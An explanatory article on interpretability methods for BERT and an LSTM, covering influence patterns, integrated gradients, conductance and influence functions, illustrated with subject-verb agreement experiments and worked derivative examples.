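# Influence patterns in BERT: tracing predictions through layers and back to training data

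## BERT's layers and the two meanings of influence

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It processes a whole passage at once and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them.

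Influence methods are mathematical tools for finding what a model's prediction depends on. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced one of them, the influence pattern, in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*. An influence pattern follows the effect of an input word through particular positions and components of BERT to the output. Influence functions, despite the similar name, trace a prediction back to the training examples that shaped the model.

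Newer models have long overtaken BERT as a product. Chat assistants use models that generate text from left to right. Encoders, which represent text without generating any, now include successors to BERT such as ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT, which *NeoMME* (2026) credits with longer contexts and broader language coverage. Encoders are still often used for tasks that don't require generating text, according to *Seq vs Seq* (2025), and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends them when the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score.

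The better reason to study BERT is that it is a transformer, the same general design that underlies ChatGPT and Claude, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. It is also small enough that Lu and colleagues could run all their experiments on a single graphics card in about a day. There is also earlier work to compare with. A 2019 analysis of BERT's attention heads, which *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes as an early large-scale effort of its kind, found heads that pick out the direct objects of verbs or the determiners of nouns. Unlike the chat models, BERT uses words on both sides of a gap, so a route found in BERT is at most a hypothesis about them.

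### From a masked sentence to two scores

Lu and colleagues test BERT on sentences such as "the author that the guard likes [MASK] young". The marker [MASK] hides a verb, and BERT scores every entry in its vocabulary as a candidate for the gap. Every input begins with a second marker, [CLS], so "author" is at position 3 and [MASK] is at position 8.

BERT first looks up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of about 30,000). It then adds a vector for the token's position and another for whether the token belongs to the first or second of two text segments. The sum is the input vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models. Without the position vector, the model could not distinguish "the author that the guard likes" from the same words in a different order.

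The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. The layers share the same two-part design, but each has its own parameters. The design is almost identical to the one in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

The first part is attention. BERT-base has 12 attention heads per layer, parallel units that move information from one word position to another. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To update position 8, a head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position and divides by the square root of 64. A softmax then turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output is the average of all the value vectors under those weights:

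$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d_k$ is 64. If one head gave "author" a weight of 0.7 when updating [MASK], the value vector of "author" would make up 70% of the mixture from that head. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end and multiplies them by one more matrix to produce 768 numbers for each position.

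Now comes the skip connection. The layer copies the vector that entered the attention block past the block and adds it to what the block produced. Layer normalization follows, which rescales the 768 numbers at each position to a standard range:

$$h' = \text{LayerNorm}\big(h + \text{Attention}(h)\big)$$

The second part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. It expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, then reduces it back to 768. The feed-forward network also has its own skip connection and normalization step, but "skip connection" below means only the one around the attention block, which Lu and colleagues single out.

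The feed-forward network, both normalization steps and the skip connection act on each position separately, so only attention heads carry information from one position to another. If BERT uses the word "author" to choose the verb, information must move from position 3 to position 8 through at least one attention head, either directly or through another word such as "that". The design doesn't fix the layer in which this happens. In all the other layers, the information could stay at its position and pass upward through the skip connection.

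*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a transformer's skip connections as a shared channel, the residual stream, to which every component adds its output. This description is slightly idealized for BERT, which applies normalization after each addition. Normalization rescales the running total, so the skip connection doesn't pass an exact copy to the next layer.

After the last layer, BERT converts the vector at position 8 into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. BERT learned to make these predictions during pretraining, when Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random for it to predict. They replaced 80% of these with [MASK], swapped 10% for a random token and left 10% unchanged so that the model wouldn't depend on [MASK], which never appears in later use.

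BERT's second pretraining task was to predict, from the final vector at [CLS], whether one segment of text really followed another. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector isn't a meaningful summary of a sentence until fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. For a task with $K$ labels, fine-tuning adds a matrix that turns the 768 numbers at [CLS] into $K$ scores, and it also adjusts all of BERT's existing parameters. So in a model fine-tuned to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, the route to explain ends at [CLS] rather than at [MASK], where it ends in the example sentence.

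### Subject-verb agreement as a test

English verbs in the present tense agree with their subject, as in "the author *is* young" and "the authors *are* young". The rule is easy to apply when the subject and verb are adjacent, but it takes some grasp of sentence structure when other nouns come between them. So Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used it in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* to test the LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time.

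Their standard example is "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". A model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would predict "is". "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. "The author that the guard likes [MASK] young" has no attractor because both nouns are singular, so matching the most recent noun gives the right answer. Changing the clause to "that the guards like" makes "guards" an attractor.

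In most real sentences, the number of the verb is easy to predict. Linzen and colleagues gave one LSTM only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still picked the correct number about 95% of the time. An LSTM that saw all the words and was trained specifically to predict the verb's number had an overall error rate of 0.83%. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, though, its error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and with four attractors it was 17.6%. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard cases. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar, and the evidence has to come from sentences with attractors.

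Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, ran the test on BERT. Because BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, he gave it the complete sentence with only the verb masked, and counted it as correct if it scored the right verb form above the wrong one. He expected BERT to fail because its only built-in information about word order comes from the position vectors. On sentences from Wikipedia, BERT-base was right 97% of the time with one attractor (24,031 sentences) and with four (254 sentences).

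Goldberg cautions against comparing these results directly with the LSTMs'. BERT was trained on more data and had access to the words after the verb, which sometimes reveal whether the verb should be singular or plural. He therefore dropped "is" and "are" from the Wikipedia test, since a noun that follows them often shows the number. The constructed sentence about the author avoids the problem because "young" has the same form in singular and plural.

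Lu and colleagues used this template, among others, on a BERT with 6 layers and 8 attention heads per layer, and gave BERT-base for comparison. Their accuracies for sentences of the form "the author that the guard likes [MASK] young" were:

| Subject ("author") | Noun in the clause ("guard") | 6-layer BERT | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| singular | plural (attractor) | 0.92 | 0.96 |
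| plural | singular (attractor) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| plural | plural | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All the errors are in the rows with an attractor, so the second noun affects the choice at least some of the time. We can't tell from the accuracies how its effect reaches the verb position, or whether the subject's effect takes the same route.

Pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail are still a common test of language models, and *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) extends the approach to many languages.

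### Measuring influence with derivatives

The basic tool is the derivative, which measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. If raising an input number by 0.01 raises an output by 0.02, the derivative is about 2, and if the output doesn't change, the derivative is 0. Software can compute the derivatives of one output with respect to every input number in a single backward pass through the network, so it takes little compute to find which inputs the output is sensitive to.

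It has to be a single output, however, and BERT produces about 30,000 scores for each gap. The user therefore picks a quantity of interest, the one number whose causes are sought. For the example sentence Lu and colleagues take the score of "is" minus the score of "are":

$$q(f(x)) = f(x)_{\text{is}} - f(x)_{\text{are}}$$

where $x$ stands for the input vectors and $f$ for the model. The subtraction matters. Plenty of things in the sentence raise the score of "is" merely because a verb fits the gap, and they raise "are" just as much. In the difference these effects cancel, and what is left concerns number.

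Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, a study of image classifiers. They subtracted one network's score for "convertible" from its score for "sports car" and looked for the internal unit with the most influence on the difference. That unit responded to the region around the car's hard top, where one would expect the two to differ.

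A derivative at a single point can mislead where a function is flat, and neural networks have many flat stretches. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, which suggests that $x$ has no effect on the output. But changing $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

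The remedy is to average the derivative over more than one point. Leino and colleagues define distributional influence as the derivative of the quantity of interest averaged over a chosen set of inputs. In the notation of Lu and colleagues:

$$g(x; q, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(x)}\left[\frac{\partial q(f(z))}{\partial z}\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}(x)$ is the set of inputs to average over, with their probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If $\mathcal{D}(x)$ contains only $x$, the average is the ordinary derivative at $x$. The definition also applies to a unit inside the network, with the derivative taken with respect to that unit's output, and influence patterns build on this.

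For BERT, Lu and colleagues average along the straight line from a neutral baseline input $x_b$ to the real input $x$, in practice using 50 points. Points on the line are given by $x_b + a(x - x_b)$, with $a$ running from 0 to 1. (Their paper misprints the formula as $x + a(x - x_b)$, which would lead away from the baseline.)

Multiplying this average by the distance travelled, $x - x_b$, gives integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues. The reason for multiplying is a short piece of calculus. Write $q(x)$ for $q(f(x))$. By the chain rule, the total change in $q$ along the line is

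$$q(x) - q(x_b) = \sum_i (x_i - x_{b,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial q}{\partial x_i}\big(x_b + a(x - x_b)\big)\, da$$

The integral is the average derivative for input $i$, or its distributional influence. Each term of the sum is the integrated gradient of one input, and the terms add up to the whole change in $q$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. A word in BERT has 768 input numbers, so its share of the change is the sum of 768 terms.

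The example $q = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(2, 3)$, is small enough to work out by hand. Points on the line between the baseline and the input have the form $(2a, 3a)$.

- The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3a$ on the line and averages 1.5. Multiplied by the distance 2, this gives 3.
- The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which equals $2a$ and averages 1. Multiplied by the distance 3, this also gives 3.

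The total is 6, which equals the change in $q$ from 0 to 6. Using only the derivatives at the end point $(2, 3)$ would have given 6 for each input and a total of 12, twice the actual change. The distributional influences, 1.5 and 1, differ from the shares, 3 and 3, because an influence is a rate of change and must be multiplied by the distance its input moves to give a share.

The even split depends on following the straight line. Suppose instead that $x_1$ goes from 0 to 2 first and $x_2$ moves only afterwards. During the first leg $q$ stays at 0, so $x_1$ receives 0 and $x_2$ receives all 6, which leaves the total unchanged.

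Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by arguing that no other single path always gives equal shares to inputs that play identical roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts this as a reason to treat the straight line as standard, but notes that each such proof considers only methods and paths of a kind chosen in advance. This seems right, since the total is a mathematical fact about the model, while its division among inputs is partly a convention, though a well-motivated one.

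The baseline is also a choice, and it affects what is measured. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros for text. Lu and colleagues use the vector of [MASK], arguing that it is a word with no information, so their measurement covers everything that "author" contributes beyond an unknown word. An earlier paper with the same first author, *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020), puts the baseline halfway between the singular and plural forms of the noun. This cancels what "author" and "authors" share, so the measurement isolates grammatical number.

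With any of these baselines, most points on the line don't correspond to an English word. The model still produces outputs at these points, but it was never trained on them directly, and it is hard to say how much this distorts the averages.

### Two questions under one word

So far we have held the trained model fixed and considered what would happen to the prediction if a word, or some component inside BERT, were different. We can ask this without knowing anything about the text BERT was trained on.

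Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, instead ask how a prediction would have changed if a particular training example had been absent. The test sentence stays the same, but the parameters change because the model is trained on different data. Retraining the model for every example would take far too much computation, so they estimate the change with an influence function, which also uses derivatives, here to calculate the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight.

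Both kinds of influence describe how a quantity of interest $q(x, \theta)$ changes, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Component influence is the effect of varying $x$, or something computed from it, while $\theta$ stays fixed. Training-data influence is the effect of varying the training set, which changes $\theta$, for a fixed $x$.

The two kinds of method also give different kinds of answers. For the example sentence, the first could show that "author" pushes the choice towards "is", while the second could show that some sentence in Wikipedia, perhaps one without the word "author", made BERT more likely to answer "is". *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) draws the same contrast for language models, between heatmaps over the words of an input and scores for training examples. In that paper, a positive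 score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. These scores aren't on the same scale as the influence of a word, and one can't infer either from the other. "Author" may matter a great deal in this sentence even if no single training sentence mattered much, since BERT could learn the same rule from millions of others.

Influence patterns answer only the first question. A pattern is a sequence of points inside the model that represents all the routes passing through them in that order. Computing its influence requires the trained parameters and an input sentence, but no training data. Answering the second question does require the training data, so for some of BERT's successors, nobody outside the original team can do it. For example, ModernBERT, which *Seq vs Seq* ranks as the best-performing encoder of its type, was released without its training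 data.

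## Counting every path in a smaller network

Before turning to BERT, Lu, Mardziel and Datta, with Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson, tried path tracing on an LSTM, where they could measure the influence along every path from the subject to the verb. The network has two layers of 650 units each. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) had trained it in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* to predict the next word of Wikipedia text from a vocabulary of 50,000, with no special training on subject-verb agreement.

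This LSTM does much better than the word-predicting LSTM of Linzen and colleagues, which did worse than chance on hard sentences. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports an accuracy of 93.9% on the Linzen sentences.

An LSTM updates two lists of numbers after each word. The cell state $c_t$ is its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$ goes on to the next layer and the next word. Three gates control the update, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state:

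$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \qquad\quad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is added. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network could store "plural" in a cell at "boys", then keep the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb.

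### One term for each path

The quantity of interest is again a difference between two verb scores, here the correct form's score minus the wrong form's, so positive influence always favours the correct verb. The baseline is the number-neutral vector halfway between "boys" and "boy". Integrated gradients from this baseline to "boys", with the other words unchanged, measure how much the plural form raises the score of "greet" relative to "greets".

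The chain rule then splits that amount among the paths. Suppose an input reaches the score by two routes. On the first, raising the input by 1 raises an intermediate value by 3, and each unit of that value raises the score by 2, so the route contributes 3 × 2 = 6. On the second, the two derivatives are 4 and −1, and the route contributes −4. The total derivative is 6 − 4 = 2. With any number of routes,

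$$\chi = \sum_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,d_{p,1}(z)\; d_{p,2}(z) \cdots d_{p,k}(z)\,\big]$$

where $p$ runs over the paths, $d_{p,1}$ to $d_{p,k}$ are the derivatives along the successive edges of path $p$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of points on the line from the baseline to the noun. Each path gets one term, and the terms add up to the whole influence $\chi$.

The number of paths depends on what counts as a node. Lu and colleagues treated each gate, candidate, cell state and hidden state as one node per layer and word, although each is a list of 650 numbers. Within a layer, an input can reach the hidden state at the same word through the forget gate, the input gate, the candidate or the output gate. With these four routes in each of two layers, there are 4 × 4 = 16 paths in "the boy greets the guy", where the verb directly follows the subject. When other words come between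 them, influence can pass from each word to the next through the cell state or the hidden state, and it can move up to the second layer at any word along the way, so the number of paths grows quickly.

### The primary path

The test sentences came from Lakretz and colleagues, who had built them from fixed templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. In all three templates that Lu and colleagues report, the same path had the largest positive influence:

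| Example | Words between subject and verb | Paths from the subject | Share of the primary path, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 0 | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| the boy near the car greets | 3 | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| the boy near the car kindly greets | 4 | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

At the subject, this primary path passes through the first layer's candidate, cell state and hidden state, then through the second layer's candidate into its cell state. It stays there, word after word, until the network predicts the verb. Lu and colleagues call it the simplest way to store a "number bit", since the network doesn't have to process it at later words.

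A share of 3% is still large here, because an even split among 41,561 paths would give each about 0.002%. The primary path leads on average, but other paths were stronger in some sentences with plural subjects. When Lu and colleagues compared the primary path with a randomly drawn path in a randomly drawn sentence, the primary path had more influence practically every time for singular subjects and in 91 to 93% of draws for plural ones.

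The shares also refer only to positive influence. In the two-route example above, the first route has 100% of the positive influence, but its contribution of 6 is three times the total. Lu and colleagues write in their later BERT paper that a single path is responsible for "most" of the effect in LSTMs. That overstates the result, because the share was under half even in the shortest sentences and under a tenth in the longest.

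Lu and colleagues' explanation for the lower share with plural subjects is probably wrong, at least in the form they gave it. They suggest that English text contains more plural verb forms, which gives the network a "default signal" for the plural, so the path contributes less. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found the opposite default in the same network. They separated out the part of each prediction that comes from the network's fixed constants, which are the same for every sentence. That part alone favoured the singular verb almost every time, even though plural verbs were over five times as frequent in the training text. Newer models show a similar asymmetry. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, made the small transformer Pythia-70M produce singular verbs after plural subjects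 by removing its internal features for "plural", whereas removing the "singular" features had less effect. They got similar results in two larger models.

### Two neurons

Lu and colleagues next divided the last stretch of the primary path, which runs through the second layer's cell state, into 650 paths, one for each neuron. This is easy because each neuron's cell state passes directly only to the same neuron at the next word. Neurons 125 and 337 consistently had the most influence.

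Lakretz and colleagues had already found the same two neurons by setting each of the network's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measuring the loss of accuracy. Zeroing neuron 125 (their unit 776) cut accuracy from 92% to 48% for plural subjects followed by a singular attractor. Zeroing neuron 337 (their unit 988) cut it from 87% to 54% for singular subjects followed by a plural one. No other unit had a comparable effect. Because the two methods work so differently, it is very unlikely that they identified the same pair out of 1,300 by chance.

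Lakretz and colleagues and Lu and colleagues disagree about what the two neurons do. In the zeroing test, each neuron mattered for only one grammatical number, and neither mattered when the verb came right after the subject, so Lakretz and colleagues called them long-range units. Lu and colleagues found that both neurons were influential for singular and plural subjects, including in short sentences. They point out that zero needn't be a neutral value for a neuron, so setting it to zero may push the network towards singular or plural.

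For short sentences there is another explanation. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten more units that hold the grammatical number of the most recent noun. These can stand in for the missing neuron when nothing separates subject and verb, and accuracy on the easy sentences fell significantly when the ten were zeroed together. With this backup, the intact network can be sensitive to a neuron, as measured by a derivative, and still do without it when it is deleted. But the drop in accuracy from zeroing the ten units also counts against Lu and colleagues' claim that neurons 125 and 337 are the *only* important ones in short sentences.

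If so few neurons store a subject's grammatical number, the network should have trouble with two subjects at once. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested this on an Italian LSTM, using sentences built like "the boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers". As predicted, the network handled the outer verb ("know") but scored below chance on the inner one ("watches"). People also made more errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance.

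Agreement can be similarly concentrated in a transformer. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect in pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. Replacing their activity with average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. The researchers chose these parts using a gradient score and then pruned them by hand, and they note that another head and other neurons also carry some of the signal.

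### Attractors on the same route

In "the boys near the car greet", "car" should have no grammatical effect on the verb. Lu and colleagues measured its influence by applying the same method to the second noun. A singular second noun after a plural subject pushed BERT towards the wrong verb form in 94% of sentences, and a plural one after a singular subject did so in 77%. When the two nouns matched in number, the second usually pushed BERT towards the right form.

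The second noun has its own version of the primary path. The influence along it was smaller than along the subject's path, and it was negative for attractors. This path carried 24 to 31% of the second noun's positive influence (negative influence, for attractors) in the three-word gap and 4 to 9% in the longer sentences. The subject's path kept the same share with an attractor as without one (10% for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones in the three-word gap). So an attractor adds its own signal to the same memory and doesn't seem to block the subject's. The network errs when the sum of the signals favors the wrong verb form.

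### Fixing the gates at their average values

Thousands of weak paths could together matter more than one strong one. To check, Lu and colleagues ran what they call a compression test. They let some parts of the network respond to the sentence and fixed others at their average over all sentences. They avoided zeros because a forget gate at zero would wipe the memory. The accuracies for sentences like "the boy near the car greets" were:

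| Version of the network | Both singular | Singular subject, plural attractor | Plural subject, singular attractor | Both plural | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | .95 | .74 | .80 | .97 | .87 |
| Second noun's primary path removed | .95 | .94 | .92 | .91 | .93 |
| Subject's primary path removed | .77 | .36 | .24 | .66 | .51 |
| Both removed | .66 | .64 | .34 | .39 | .51 |
| Only the subject's primary path kept | .71 | .75 | .69 | .68 | .70 |

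Removing the second noun's path made the network more accurate than the original. The gain came entirely from sentences with attractors. Accuracy fell when both nouns were plural, because the path had helped the network predict correctly in those sentences.

The separate columns show that without the subject's path, accuracy was well above one half when the nouns matched and well below it when they didn't, as one would expect if the verb now followed the wrong noun. Lu and colleagues describe the mean of .51 as guessing, but guessing would not produce this difference. With both paths removed, the network was right about 65% of the time for singular subjects and 37% for plural ones. This lean towards the singular fits the default that Jumelet and colleagues found.

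Lu and colleagues removed a path by fixing the candidates of both layers at the noun in question, which blocks every path through either candidate. By the same counting rules as before, this blocks 2,152 of the subject's 6,946 paths, or 31%, so the drop to .51 can't be attributed to the primary path alone.

The last row is a cleaner test because everything else is fixed, leaving the primary path as the only route from the subject to the verb. Accuracy was .70 with this path alone, about halfway between guessing and the full network. In the longer sentences with an adverb, it was .69, against .96 for the full network. The primary path therefore carries a usable signal, but the network needs other paths to reach its full accuracy.

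### Why the count can't be repeated for BERT

Lu and colleagues measured every path, so we know they didn't miss a stronger one, as a search of some of the paths could. This applies to paths through whole gates, since the paths through individual neurons are far too numerous to list. Lu and colleagues divided only the primary path into neurons, and only along one stretch. Their comparison of every path is also limited to gaps of up to four words, and they speculate that the primary path would no longer be the strongest in longer sentences.

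Checking every path soon becomes impractical as the gap gets longer. Adding the word "kindly" multiplied the number of paths by six, and by the same counting rules, a gap of eight words would give about 39 million paths.

In BERT, the number of paths grows with every layer because attention lets each position draw on all the others. For sentences of just over ten words, the BERT paper by Lu and colleagues gives at least $10^{6}$ paths if the only nodes are the vectors at each position and layer, and at least $10^{11}$ if attention heads and skip connections are separate nodes. At a million paths per second, going through $10^{11}$ paths would take more than a day for one sentence, and they wanted to study 1,000 sentences of each type. They therefore switched to a greedy search, which builds up a path one layer at a time. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023)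 points out that this approximation might not find the correct paths.

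## How influence patterns are defined and found in BERT

The greedy search works on a computation graph, where nodes represent the model's intermediate results and edges show which results depend directly on others. A graph of BERT could include every individual addition and multiplication, but each extra node adds paths and makes each path harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues use two graphs, aiming for as few nodes and edges as possible while still showing the structures of interest.

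### Two graphs of the same model

The embedding-level graph has one node for each token position after each layer, representing the whole vector at that position. "The author that the guard likes [MASK] young" has 11 tokens, counting the full stop and the opening and closing markers, [CLS] and [SEP]. In the 6-layer BERT, this gives 11 input nodes and 66 nodes above them. The last node is the quantity of interest, the score of "is" minus the score of "are", which BERT computes from the final vector at [MASK]. Each position has an edge to every position in the next layer because attention lets any position use information from any other. The edges include everything inside the layer, including the feed-forward network and the normalization steps.

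The attention-level graph splits each of these edges into parallel routes, one for each of the eight attention heads. If an edge connects the same position in consecutive layers, the skip connection is a ninth route. An early version of the paper, *Abstracting Influence Paths for Explaining (Contextualization of) BERT Models* (2020), describes skip connections as "copy" operations and attention heads as "transfer" operations. These terms are helpful, although a head can also pass a position's information to the same position in the next layer.

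The derivative along a route through an attention head depends on more than the head's attention weight. If a number in the vector of "author" changes, so do the key and value vectors that the head computes for "author". The change in the key changes the weight that [MASK] gives to "author". The derivative includes the effects of both this change in weight and the change in the value vector.

The path counts of at least $10^6$ and $10^{11}$ are easiest to obtain by working backwards from [MASK] after layer 6. With ten words, a path can come from any of ten positions at each of the six steps down to the input, which gives $10^6$ paths. In the attention-level graph, each step back has 8 × 10 routes through heads and one through the skip connection, which gives $81^6$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{11}$, paths.

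These totals include all ten possible starting words. The 11-token example sentence has $11^5 = 161{,}051$ paths from "author" alone in the embedding-level graph and about $4.5 \times 10^{10}$ in the attention-level graph. For BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 12 heads, the attention-level graph has roughly $3 \times 10^{25}$ paths over all starting words.

### A pattern as a set of paths

An influence pattern is a sequence of nodes $\pi = [\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots, \pi_n]$ in which at least one path leads from each node to the next. The nodes needn't be neighbours in the graph. A pattern stands for every path that passes through all of its nodes in order, whatever it does in between:

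$$\gamma(\pi) = \{\,p \in \mathcal{P} : \pi \subseteq p\,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all paths from the first node to the last. For example, one pattern starts at "author", passes through the position of "that" after layer 3, and ends at the quantity of interest. Its paths can pass through any of the 11 positions in layers 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the pattern stands for $11^4 = 14{,}641$ paths in the embedding-level graph. A pattern with only a first and a last node stands for all 161,051 paths, and one that includes a node in every layer stands for a single path.

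The influence of a pattern is the total influence of its paths:

$$\mathcal{I}(x, \pi) = \sum_{p \in \gamma(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(x)}\left[\prod_i \frac{\partial p_i(z)}{\partial p_{i-1}(z)}\right]$$

Each term is an average of a product of derivatives, the same quantity that Lu and colleagues computed for every path in the LSTM. If the pattern has only a first and a last node, the sum is the word's distributional influence.

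Every path visits exactly one position in each layer. So if we split the paths from "author" by their position after layer 3, the influences of the 11 resulting patterns add up to the total influence of "author". Some of these influences may be negative, in which case another can be larger than the total.

### Computing a pattern without listing its paths

The definition alone wouldn't save any work, since it adds up the paths one by one. The proposition that makes patterns usable is a form of the chain rule, and Lu and colleagues prove it in an appendix:

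$$\mathcal{I}(x, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(x)}\left[\prod_i \frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)}\right]$$

The product now runs over the few nodes of the pattern, and the sum over paths has disappeared.

To see why, take a pattern $[s, k, t]$ with one node in the middle, and suppose that two routes lead from $s$ to $k$, with derivative products of 2 and 3. Two more lead from $k$ to $t$, with products of 5 and −1. Any first half can continue with any second half, so there are four paths:

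$$2 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot (-1) + 3 \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot (-1) = 20$$

Multiplying out $(2 + 3) \times (5 - 1)$ gives the same four terms, so it also equals 20. By the chain rule, the first bracket is the derivative of $k$ with respect to $s$, since it adds up all the routes between them. The second bracket is the derivative of $t$ with respect to $k$. We can therefore multiply two derivatives instead of listing every path, however many there are. If the pattern has more nodes, we repeat the argument for each pair of consecutive nodes.

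The argument so far covers a single input $z$. The definition averages each path over many inputs and then adds up the paths. Because an average of sums equals a sum of averages, we can add first and average afterwards. But we can't exchange the average with the product, so we have to multiply the derivatives together at each of the 50 points between the baseline and the real input before averaging.

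The product covers only paths through the named nodes. If another route from $s$ to $t$ bypassed $k$ and had a product of 7, the full derivative of $t$ with respect to $s$ would rise to 27, but the influence of the pattern would stay at 20. The appendix is confusing on this point because its first step equates the derivative across the whole pattern with the derivative up to $\pi_k$ times the derivative from $\pi_k$ onwards. In ordinary calculus, this is true only if every route goes through $\pi_k$. The result is still correct, because the proof defines the derivative across the whole pattern as a sum over the pattern's own paths.

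The factors are matrices rather than single numbers. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* uses a BERT with the same 6 layers and 8 heads, whose vectors are 512 numbers long. The derivative of one vector with respect to another is a 512 × 512 matrix, with one entry for the effect of each number in the lower vector on each number in the upper one. The order of multiplication therefore matters. At the output end, the derivative of the quantity of interest is a row of 512 numbers. Multiplying this row by each matrix in turn, down to the input, gives a row with one derivative for each number in the input vector of "author".

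To compare patterns, we need one number for each. As with integrated gradients, we multiply each derivative by the difference between its input and the baseline, $x - x_b$, and add up the 512 results. Large contributions can cancel in this sum, so a node has zero influence if half the numbers in its vector contribute strongly towards "is" and the other half equally strongly towards "are".

### Conductance and internal influence

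A pattern with exactly one internal node is equivalent to an older measure. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, asked how much of an input's integrated gradient flows through a given hidden unit $y$, and they called the answer conductance:

$$\text{Cond}_i^{\,y}(x) = (x_i - x_{b,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial q}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\; da$$

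The derivatives are evaluated at the point $x_b + a(x - x_b)$. The integral averages the product of the two derivatives along the line from baseline to input, and this average is the influence of the pattern $[x_i, y, q]$. Multiplying it by $x_i - x_{b,i}$ gives the conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues also sum a unit's conductance over all inputs, whereas an influence pattern always starts at one word.

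Conductance has the completeness property of integrated gradients. The conductances of all units in any one layer add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the input. A unit's conductance is zero if the unit doesn't affect the output or isn't affected by the input.

Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues introduced with distributional influence, leaves out the input's effect on the unit. They cut the network into a lower part $h$ and an upper part $g$, so that the whole network is $g(h(x))$. They then average the derivative of the upper part with respect to a unit at the cut:

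$$\chi_y = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\partial q}{\partial y}\right]$$

In a tiny network where $y = -x$ and $q = y$, the output falls from 0 to −1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The internal influence of $y$ is +1, but its conductance is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the +1 an incorrect sign. It seems fairer to say that internal influence measures something different, the effect of $y$ on the output, since raising $y$ would raise the output. But anyone tracing the effect of the input also needs to know that the input lowered $y$.

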